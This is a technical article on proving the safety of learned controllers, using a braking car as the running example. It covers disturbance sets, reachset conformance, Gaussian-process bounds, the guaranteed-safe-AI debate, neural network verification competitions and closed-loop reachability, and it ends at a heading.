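Here xₖ is the state at time step k, uₖ is the command, f is the model's prediction of the next state, and wₖ is the error in that prediction. The disturbance set, W, contains every value of wₖ that the engineers allow for. A proof must hold for every sequence of disturbances from W.

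Suppose the car typically brakes at 7 m/s² and the engineers allow for a deviation of 1 m/s² either way. The model then predicts a range of stopping distances, from 18.6 to 23.3 metres, and the guarantee has to use the upper end. Uncertainty also accumulates over time. After two seconds of braking from 15 m/s, the car may have stopped or may still be doing 3 m/s.

The result is only as reliable as the disturbance set W. Researchers typically either assume this set is known in advance or estimate it from data. *Computation of Input Disturbance Sets for Constrained Output Reachability* (Mulagaleti, Bemporad and Zanon, 2021) instead starts from the outputs the system is allowed to produce and computes the disturbances it can tolerate. For a car that must stop within 25 metres, this calculation gives a minimum deceleration of about 5.5 m/s², which engineers can check on a test track.

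To estimate W from data, researchers can start with one-step prediction errors. They use the model to predict the next state from a measured one, then subtract the prediction from the measured value. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) does this for a pole balanced on a cart, a chemical reactor and a quadrotor drone, and attributes the whole mismatch between model and data to W. The set must also be large enough to cover predictions several steps ahead, so it may be larger than necessary.

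### Enlarging the model until it covers the data

Reachset conformance is a more systematic way to choose W. A model is reachset-conformant if its reachable set, all the outputs it can produce from a given start and a given sequence of commands, contains everything the real system can do from the same start with the same commands. In symbols, with M for the model, T for the true system and 𝒴ₖ for the set of possible outputs at step k:

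𝒴ₖ(M) ⊇ 𝒴ₖ(T) for every k

If no output in the larger set is dangerous, then no output in the smaller set is dangerous either, so a safety proof for the model also holds for the machine.

Engineers cannot observe everything a real system might do, so they test conformance on recorded runs. In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) replay the commands from each run in the model and compute the reachable set over time. If a measurement falls outside the set, the model fails and its uncertainty has to grow. They look for the smallest uncertainty that covers every measurement, because an enormous set would also conform but would make almost any manoeuvre look dangerous. The search is fast for linear models, because they can subtract the model's nominal prediction from each measurement and find a single set that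 covers the remaining errors from all the runs.

An older approach, set-membership identification, looks for the single true value of each parameter, such as a robot arm's mass, and needs a limit on the measurement error in advance. Liu and colleagues cite experiments on real robot arms in which this method frequently found no value that fitted all the data, so the researchers had to raise the error limits by hand. Conformance testing avoids this problem because it derives the size of the uncertainty from the data. It also needs to cover only the outputs that matter, so a braking model must cover the car's speed and position but can leave out the temperature of the brake fluid. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) extends conformance testing to robots that touch objects, where the equations change abruptly on contact.

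In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a car's brake system on a test bench. One model covered all the operating conditions and hardware variants. They modelled a hydraulic unit with unknown inner workings from its inputs and outputs alone. They also proved that conformant models of separate parts, connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, form a conformant model of the whole. If a brake system has three parts with five variants each, engineers can therefore analyse 15 part variants instead of 125 complete systems. If a supplier changes a part, engineers can enlarge its uncertainty set at once and tighten it after new measurements.

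Lützow and colleagues say that such a model can give conservative predictions even for untested conditions, with a stated probability. That can be true only of conditions similar to the recorded ones, because stops on dry asphalt do not show how the car brakes on ice. Even in unchanged conditions, the data support a much weaker claim than the car needs. If the engineers record 100 stops, the chance that the next one will be worse than all of them is one in 101, or about 1 per cent. To support a claim of 10⁻⁷, they need many more stops or a physical reason why the deceleration cannot fall much further, such as a known minimum grip for that tyre on that surface.

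*Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) describes a hardware experiment that shows how easy it is to collect too little data. Motion-capture cameras tracked a car-like robot, one-tenth scale, as it drove. (A zonotope is a symmetric, flat-sided shape that is convenient for storing a reachable set because computers can add and transform it quickly.) The researchers estimated both the model and its disturbance set from three pooled runs, which gave 261 samples at ten per second, or about 26 seconds of driving. They kept a separate run for testing the guarantee. The paper reports that an estimate from a single run was too optimistic and did not generalise, because it missed the variation between runs. Data for a real car would also have to cover different tyres, loads and roads, which 26 seconds of driving cannot represent.

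### Error bounds from Gaussian processes

Disturbance sets often have the same size everywhere, even where the engineers have plenty of data. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that instead provides a separate uncertainty for each input. The engineers choose a kernel, a formula for how similar the outputs at two inputs should be. From the kernel and the measurements, the model computes a prediction μ(x) for each input x and a standard deviation σ(x) that is small near the data and grows with distance from them.

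For the car, x could be the speed, road temperature and wetness, and the true function f(x) the deceleration the brakes achieve. Sayak Ray Chowdhury and Aditya Gopalan proved a widely used error bound in 2017. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every x at once:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x), where β = B + R √( 2 (γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

R is an upper limit on the measurement noise, and γ is the most information that a given number of measurements could provide about the function. The smoothness constant B is an upper limit on how sharply the true function can vary, measured by the kernel's associated norm.

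Suppose β is 5 and the predicted deceleration is 7 m/s². On dry roads, where the engineers have many measurements, σ might be 0.2. The deceleration is then at least 6 m/s², and the car stops within 23.3 metres. In light rain, where they have few measurements, σ might be 0.6. The lower limit then falls to 4 m/s² and the stopping distance rises to 32.6 metres, even though the prediction is the same. The car can compensate for the lack of data by driving more slowly.

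The weak point is B, which describes the function that the engineers are trying to learn. They therefore rarely know B, and no finite set of measurements can establish it. However densely they measure the grip along a street, a wet manhole cover may lie between two of the measured points. If they set B too low by 3, the correct β is 8 instead of 5. The guaranteed deceleration on the dry road is then only 5.4 m/s² and the car may need 25.3 metres, but the engineers cannot detect the error from the calculation. In practice, engineers often choose β by convention or trial and error, which gives a useful estimate, but the theorem no longer covers it.

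The theorem also assumes that the kernel suits f and that f does not change while the engineers collect data, but brake wear can change f. As in the earlier formula for probabilistic guarantees, δ accounts for the chance that the data produce a false bound, and a low failure rate elsewhere in the calculation does not offset that chance.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

All these methods enlarge the model to allow for what the engineers do not know. Some critics think this cannot produce a guarantee about the real world, because a proof is always about symbols. They mainly criticize the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, whose approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts: a world model that describes the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification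 according to the model.

Andrew Dickson notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers used a verification tool to show that the Mars rover Perseverance's landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect code would leave the other 80 per cent. Driverless cars, he notes, do not come with a proof that they will not crash either. He argues that engineers can at most hope for a guarantee about a rough approximation of a system's behaviour over a short time, and that they will rarely be able to measure the starting conditions in enough detail.

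In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, says that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time examining particular threats directly.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the position paper, answers both. It accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do. For example, a model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. The model can also begin from a range of starting conditions, which weakens the point about them. If sensors show the system departing from the model, a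 monitor can hand control to a more cautious backup. The reply also argues that certainty and mere estimates are not the only options, because one can prove an upper limit on a probability.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people the same way. A model could allow a pedestrian to do anything within certain limits, such as a maximum walking speed, without trying to predict what the pedestrian will do within them.

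In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, says that the known laws of physics completely describe ordinary experience, and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Another commenter replies that engineers mostly rely on measurements and application-specific approximations, and overbuild their machines to suppress effects they cannot model. The second description is more accurate for cars, since engineers learn how well a tyre grips by testing it rather than by deriving the answer from particle physics.

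The critics are right that no proof can establish its own assumptions. But Hatfield-Dodds's objection is weaker for the car than for AI in general, because the assumptions of the car's proof can be easier to test than its safety. Nobody can test every possible encounter with a pedestrian, but a test driver can measure the car's deceleration on a hundred streets, and the proof then extends those measurements to untested encounters.

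The reply does not settle whether a sound model can also be useful. Engineers can easily make a model sound by having it allow for more conditions. If the car's model allows for ice, with a deceleration of 1 m/s², the guaranteed stopping distance at 15 m/s is 117 metres. To stop within 23.3 metres, the car would have to drive at 6.5 m/s (23 km/h) all year round. Excluding ice from the operating domain makes the guarantee useful again, but then the car has to recognise ice. Braking depends on a few measurable quantities, so engineers can probably find a compromise. Dickson's main examples, such as whether a new virus would harm people, involve far more unknowns, and a model wide enough to be sound might rule out almost nothing.

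Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theoretical understanding later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Bridge engineers still use approximate models, though, and add generous safety margins. Their success therefore supports using models with allowances for error more than hoping for an exact model.

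### The ARIA programme

The largest public test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Under the original 2024 plan, researchers would show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields, such as energy networks and clinical trials, with a "gatekeeper" checking its outputs against mathematical guarantees.

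The programme has since abandoned an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. The programme would also broaden its focus beyond the control of physical systems and build tools for checking software, hardware and other things.

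His successor, Nora Ammann, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that the £18 million now goes towards the tools and that the first applications are in cybersecurity. Energy, transport, medical devices and other physical systems are to follow as the tools mature. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. ARIA is now inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which other specialists will try to break.

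None of this shows that physical guarantees are infeasible. Dalrymple attributed the change to the pace of AI progress and the faster feedback researchers get from work on information technology. But proofs about software do not resolve Dickson's objection, which concerns everything outside the software. The programme ends in 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will invite another round of applications before then.

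## Proving limits on what a trained network can output

The stopping distance of 23.3 metres on a dry road assumes that the brake controller commands full braking in time. The controller is a neural network, so engineers cannot check this by reading its code. But they can treat the network as a formula and ask whether its output satisfies a given inequality for every input in a given range. For the car, they could ask whether the network commands a deceleration of at least 6 m/s² for every estimated distance from 0 to 30 metres and every speed from 0 to 15 m/s. Researchers call such a range of inputs a box, however many inputs there are.

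The box contains far too many points for testing to settle the question. Programs called verifiers can settle it, either by searching through every case exactly or by computing limits that the output cannot exceed.

### Searching every case

A typical network alternates between weighted sums and a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. Each ReLU therefore has two cases. Once a solver has fixed the case of every ReLU, the network becomes a linear formula, and a computer can quickly find its largest and smallest values.

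A tiny network shows how this works:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x from 0 to 2

The first ReLU outputs x, because x is never negative. If x is at most 1, the second outputs zero, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 1. If x is at least 1, the second outputs x − 1, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The output therefore always lies between 0 and 1.

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logic with arithmetic, automate this search. They look for an input that violates the inequality, and if they rule out every case, they have proved the property. Integer-programming solvers instead represent each choice by a variable b that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, the output r must satisfy:

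r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u b, r ≤ z − ℓ (1 − b)

With b = 0 these conditions force r to be zero, and with b = 1 they force it to equal z.

The difficulty is that the number of cases doubles with each undecided ReLU. A network with 300 of them has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good solvers skip most of these, but no known method avoids this growth in the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark from the field's annual competition that illustrates why. It translates logic puzzles into networks, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on a class of puzzles for which no fast algorithm is known. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers, add that exact solvers make little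 use of graphics processors (GPUs), which can do thousands of calculations at once.

### Computing limits instead

Bound propagation passes limits on the input through the network, layer by layer, to get limits on the output. The true output always lies within these limits, but they may be wider than necessary.

The simplest version is interval arithmetic. In the tiny network, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent even though they share the same x. For y to be 2, x would have to be 2 in the first term and at most 1 in the second.

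A linear relaxation keeps track of x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z runs from ℓ to u, with zero in between, the upper line joins the ends of the curve and the lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. For the second ReLU, z = x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, which gives:

α (x − 1) ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2

Subtracting this from x gives limits on the output:

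x/2 ≤ y ≤ x − α (x − 1)

The left side is never below 0. With α = 0, the right side is x, which can reach 2, so y lies in [0, 2]. With α = 1, the right side is always 1, so y lies in [0, 1], which is the exact range. For α between 0 and 1, the upper limit is 2 − α.

Every permitted α gives a valid limit, so a program can try many and keep the best without risking a false proof. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes for all the undecided ReLUs in a large network, using the same kind of gradient calculation that trains networks. To compute a limit, it works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with lines until the limit depends only on the network's inputs. According to Li and colleagues' tutorial, one such pass takes about as long as computing one gradient.

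### When the box has to be split

Sometimes no choice of slopes gives limits that are tight enough. If x runs from −1 to 2 in the tiny network, both ReLUs are undecided. The output y still lies between 0 and 1, but the best slopes give limits of −1/3 and 4/3, which cannot prove that y is at most 1.

The verifier then cuts the input range in half at 0.5. On the lower half, the second ReLU is always zero, and the output limits are 0 and 0.5. On the upper half, the first ReLU always passes x on, and the limits are 0.5 and 1. Together, these limits give the exact output range. In this procedure, called branch-and-bound, the verifier discards every part on which it has proved the property and splits the remaining parts again. On a GPU, it can process tens of thousands of parts at once.

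With several inputs, the verifier must also choose which one to cut. Suppose it finds that the car's brake network always commands at least

7.9 − 0.09 d + 0.04 v

where d is the estimated distance in metres and v the speed in m/s. At the worst corner of the box, with d = 30 and v = 0, this is 5.2 m/s². That is less than the required 6, but it does not mean that the network ever commands so little. Distance can change the limit by 0.09 × 30 = 2.7 and speed by only 0.04 × 15 = 0.6, so a common rule is to split the distance. If the new limits are 6.4 for the near half and 6.1 for the far half, the proof is complete.

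Engineers could combine such a proof with the model of the brakes and the road to work out how much the detector can overestimate the distance while the car still stops in time. With these invented numbers, the car needs 23.3 metres to stop and the network brakes fully once the estimate is 30 metres, so the detector could overestimate by up to 6.7 metres.

α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample, because it can stop if it finds one. If the search fails, it computes limits for the whole box, and it starts splitting only if those are inconclusive. It continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them. For images, which have thousands, the verifier can instead split a ReLU into its two cases. The β in its name refers to extra numbers that it adjusts to account for the case assumed for each split ReLU.

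### Collision avoidance for aircraft

The best-known test of these methods is a set of 45 research networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

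In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an SMT solver designed for ReLUs, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property is closer to a safety requirement than most that researchers verify, because it has a physical meaning and covers a whole region of situations.

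The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, 186 questions in total. Ladner and colleagues report that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN usually took between 0.3 and 2.5 seconds, though one question took 13 seconds. Better algorithms account for only part of the gain, since computers have improved and developers have had years to tune their tools on the same questions.

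The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Most failures concern a single property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A network that violates this property may turn an aircraft needlessly, but it does not necessarily steer it into a collision. Engineers therefore have to examine what the aircraft would do in a counterexample before they judge how serious it is.

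### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP runs all tools on the same questions, using rented computers of equal cost. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, and an extended track had six more. α,β-CROWN came first in both. In the regular track it answered 3,164 questions, or 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It answered all the questions about small networks that classify sentences, which make up nearly a third of the track, and 91 per cent of the rest.

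Its results on some of the benchmarks show what makes a network hard to verify:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Synthetic "lattice" networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
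| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The lattice networks can be huge, but they have only two inputs and many of their parameters are zero. The vision transformers are far smaller, but they have thousands of inputs and use functions that are harder than ReLU to enclose between lines. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its 18 verification problems allow only one pixel to change. No tool proved any property in the traffic-sign benchmark, which is the result that matters most for cars.

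It is difficult to say how much the tools improved in a year, because the benchmarks and rules have changed and the scores are not directly comparable. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller event, with eight teams, one of which withdrew, and 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won that event too. The organisers are considering benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

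One clear advance is a new language for writing verification questions that compare several inputs or networks. Engineers could use it to ask whether a shorter distance to a pedestrian ever leads to weaker braking. In a new benchmark of 50 such questions about ACAS Xu networks, four tools found a counterexample for every one.

### Can the verifier be wrong?

A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. Even if its method is sound, bugs in its code can lead it to do so. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, but eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer.

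| Tool | Questions answered correctly | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

These figures include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they do not measure how often a tool proved something false. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. A false proof is a more serious safety problem than a spoiled counterexample because it could allow a dangerous controller onto the road.

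A lack of wrong answers doesn't show that a tool is sound either. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs and can report a property as proven when it finds no violation. Its developer calls such reports unsound, but SobolBox answered all 32 questions about the lattice networks correctly. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 properties of the vision transformers as proven, while the overall winner proved 123. That benchmark leaves out nearly all questions with known counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a tool that wrongly declared everything proven. To catch such errors, the organisers include another benchmark, whose designers hid counterexamples from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN gave its one wrong answer on that benchmark.

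The question is more pressing for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Anyone who relies on its proofs needs a reason to trust a large program that an AI system wrote. Ladner and colleagues suggest, as a longer-term goal, requiring verifiers to output their proofs so that separate programs can check them. A proof checker can be much simpler than a verifier, and engineers would then need to trust only the checker.

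### Larger networks

The networks that now control robots are often much larger than those in the competition. OpenVLA, a model for controlling robot arms released in 2024, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG-16. Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that Nvidia released for research in 2025, has about 10 billion. Car makers rarely publish the sizes of the networks in the cars they sell. The gap is wider than the parameter counts suggest, because these models are built on transformers, and many questions about even the tiny transformers in the competition were left undecided.

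Some learned components are smaller. A brake controller with two inputs could be smaller than an ACAS Xu network, and today's verifiers would probably check it in seconds. Engineers can therefore put the safety-critical decision in a small network and verify that network, but the detector that supplies its distance estimate is still large.

They can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. One competition benchmark uses image classifiers trained in this way for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The most accurate of them classifies 85 per cent of the test images correctly, whereas ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60 per cent of the images that the network's answer was correct and would stay the same under tiny changes to the image. It ran out of time on 14 per cent, even with 1,000 seconds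 for each.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

A proof usually treats the network as a formula over real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after each step. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same network but add its terms in different orders can therefore produce different outputs.

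The competition had to deal with this in 2026. It had previously accepted counterexamples that broke the question's constraints slightly, within a fixed tolerance. This changed the question, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another submitted a counterexample that was valid only within the tolerance. The organisers could in principle have counted both contradictory answers as correct.

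Under the new rule, the input must lie exactly within the permitted box. The organisers then run the network on that input in a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the tool that found the counterexample gets its points, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but other tools are not penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. Very close to the boundary, the verdict can still depend on the software and the processor.

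For the brake controller, engineers can allow for error by proving a limit slightly stricter than they need. An error of 10⁻⁴ m/s² in the commanded deceleration adds only about 0.3 millimetres to the stopping distance. This safety margin helps only if they know how large the error can be. Manufacturers often round a network's parameters to as few as eight bits so that it runs faster on a car's computer, and this rounding can change the output far more. They then have to verify the rounded network, or prove a limit on how far its output can differ from the original's. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, accounts for rounding in its own calculations when it runs on an ordinary processor, but its user must still give it the network that the car will run.

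### What the properties are about

Most of the image questions are about whether a classifier keeps its answer when an image changes slightly. For the vision transformers, each colour value may change by one step out of 255, which a person would not notice. A proof shows that no such change to that image can alter the answer. It does not show that the original answer was right or apply to any other image.

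Even questions about physical movement can be very narrow. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the task is to verify whether a classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 15 m/s covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second, so engineers would need millions of such proofs to cover its whole approach to a pedestrian, and more for different pedestrians, clothes and lighting.

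Controllers with a few measured inputs are more promising, because engineers can state what the output should be over a whole range of inputs, which they cannot do for images. Competition benchmarks of this kind include an aircraft that must taxi along a centre line, networks that help run a power grid, and the conditions that prove a controlled drone stable. Together with ACAS Xu and a set of standard control tasks, these benchmarks make up only about 12 per cent of the regular questions, but α,β-CROWN answered all but one of the questions in this group.

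## Proving that network and machine together stay within limits

The verified brake network commands a deceleration of at least 6 m/s² whenever the estimated distance is 30 metres or less, but each command changes the speed and distance that the network uses to compute the next one. To prove that the car stops in time, engineers therefore have to analyse the network and the car together as a closed loop. They can compute every state the car could reach, or find a function whose values show that it never reaches a dangerous one.

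### Correct commands, wrong outcome

Suppose the network issues a new command every 0.1 seconds and the car follows the old one between updates. If the estimated distance falls to 30 metres just after an update, the network responds almost 0.1 seconds later, and at 15 m/s the car covers another 1.5 metres. The stopping distance on a dry road rises from 23.3 to 24.8 metres, so the detector can overestimate the distance by 5.2 metres instead of 6.7. The network's outputs still match what the verifier proved, so examining the network alone would not reveal the lost 1.5 metres.

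A car can also be in the safe set when it is already too late to brake. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use the term "losing set" for the states from which the machine cannot avoid an unsafe one. They point out that blocking a command only when the next state would be unsafe is not enough, because the command that made an unsafe state unavoidable may have come many steps earlier.

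### Following every trajectory at once

Reachability analysis follows all possible trajectories together. Engineers begin with a set that contains every state the machine could start in. They use bound propagation to calculate a range containing every command the network could give in those states. They then run the states, commands and every permitted disturbance through the plant model, enclose the results in a new set, and repeat the process for each control step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, no trajectory reaches one during the time the sets cover. The machine also moves between control steps, so a full proof needs sets for those moments too.

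An example with one state variable shows the arithmetic. Let x be the tilt of a self-balancing scooter in degrees, u the network's command and w a disturbance such as wind:

next x = 1.2x + u + w

Without a command, the tilt grows by a fifth at every step. Suppose a verifier has proved that u is always within 0.05 of −0.7x for tilts of up to 1 degree, and that w is at most 0.05 in size. The next tilt is then 0.5x plus two errors that together are at most 0.1:

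|next x| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.1

If the scooter starts within 1 degree of upright, its tilt is at most 0.6 degrees after one step, 0.4 after two and 0.3 after three. This bound keeps falling towards 0.2. The set |x| ≤ 0.2 is invariant, because from a tilt of at most 0.2 degrees, the next tilt is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

The result depends on the plant model. If the true coefficient could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3, the factor 0.5 could be as high as 0.6, and the limit would settle at 0.25 instead of 0.2. An error of about 8 per cent in the model makes the final set 25 per cent wider. If the coefficient could be as high as 1.7, the factor could reach 1, the limit would grow by 0.1 at every step, and the engineers could not prove any long-run limit.

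### Why the enclosures swell

This calculation worked because it used the relation between the command and the tilt. If the engineers had kept only the two ranges, −1 to 1 for the tilt and −0.75 to 0.75 for the command, they would have had to allow for a tilt of 1 together with a command of +0.75, although the network never gives that command at that tilt. The limit on the next tilt would be 1.2 + 0.75 + 0.05 = 2, and the following limits would be 3.9 and 7.5. The computed set would keep growing forever even though the real scooter settles.

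The enclosure can also swell because of its shape, an effect researchers call wrapping error. If the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. Each step starts from the previous box, so after ten steps the enclosure is 32 times as wide as the true set.

Curved functions add more error because most tools replace them with a polynomial and a bound on how far it is off. The polynomial usually comes from a Taylor expansion, which is most accurate near a single point. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows how loose the resulting enclosure can be on a wide set, using examples such as the function 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. The function never exceeds 1, but its Taylor expansion is 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ and so on, so at x = 1 each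 term is 25 times as large as the one before. With a polynomial of degree 10, the Taylor enclosure was about 30 million times as wide as the true range. A Chebyshev expansion, which fits the function across the whole interval, gave an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide. Controllers that blend several modes of operation with smooth switches cause the same problem, and a sharper switch narrows the set that a Taylor expansion can cover.

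One way to reduce swelling is to store sets in a form that preserves the relations between quantities. In the scooter example, a tool can write the tilt as a and the command as −0.7a + 0.05b, where a and b each lie between −1 and 1. Because both contain a, most of the command cancels against the tilt when the tool adds them. Zonotopes represent sets this way, and polynomial zonotopes extend the method to curved sets.

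Another remedy is to split the starting set and follow each piece separately. The pieces stay small, but their number grows quickly. For a machine with 12 state variables, cutting every range in half gives 4,096 pieces.

If an enclosure still overlaps an unsafe region, the tool reports "unknown" because it cannot distinguish a dangerous machine from an enclosure that is too wide. Xie and Alanwar note that this result gives no information about whether the machine is safe.

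### What the tools can prove

Researchers compare such tools every year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition with a category for plants that neural networks control. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this year's results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks. Each benchmark consists of a plant model, one or more trained controllers, a set of starting states and a requirement. These are some of the results:

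| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 3,466 s |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation, in 2 to 7 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 67 s and JuliaReach in 825 s |
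| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 s and CORA in 412 s |
| Robot navigation, training on sets | 4 | 6 s | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it in 227 s, but only for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool proved it |

The quadrotor result is the most impressive of these, because the proof covers starting positions across a range of 0.8 metres along each axis and starting velocities across a range of 0.8 m/s. But it assumes that the drone starts exactly level and not rotating, and that there is no wind. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each dimension.

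The cruise control benchmark is the most similar to the braking car example. One car follows another, which suddenly starts to brake at about 2 m/s². The following car must stay at least 10 metres behind, plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. The proof covers initial gaps of 79 to 100 metres, but initial speeds that vary by only 0.2 m/s. It also ends after five seconds, when the car in front is still moving at about 23 m/s, so it does not rule out a later crash.

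Docking has only four state variables and a small controller, so dimension alone does not explain the failure. Sasaki and colleagues attribute it to the requirement, a curved limit that lets the spacecraft move faster when it is further from its target. The starting set also leaves the enclosure almost no room to widen. In the corner nearest the target, the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 m/s, and the limit there is 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach proved the requirement after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. For the pole on a cart, CORA needed a starting set 40 per cent as wide in each of the four dimensions, or less than 3 per cent of the original volume. This controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 steps, and each step can widen the enclosure.

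In the navigation task, the training method greatly affected how long verification took. The developers trained one controller normally and another on whole sets of states, so that nearby states led to similar commands. CORA needed 412 seconds for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second. Engineers can therefore make a proof easier to find by planning for it when they design the controller.

Verification results also depend on assumptions about timing and people. In the pendulum benchmark, the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it meets the requirement. The same controller fails under immrax's assumption that the network responds continuously. In another benchmark, a network advises a pilot on how to avoid a second aircraft. When the pilot's aircraft initially descends at 22.5 feet per second, it avoids a near-collision if the pilot chooses the middle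 of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

The set of solved problems has barely changed since 2025. The main improvement was speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, so they are far smaller than many that verifiers can analyse in isolation.

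### Treating the whole run as one network

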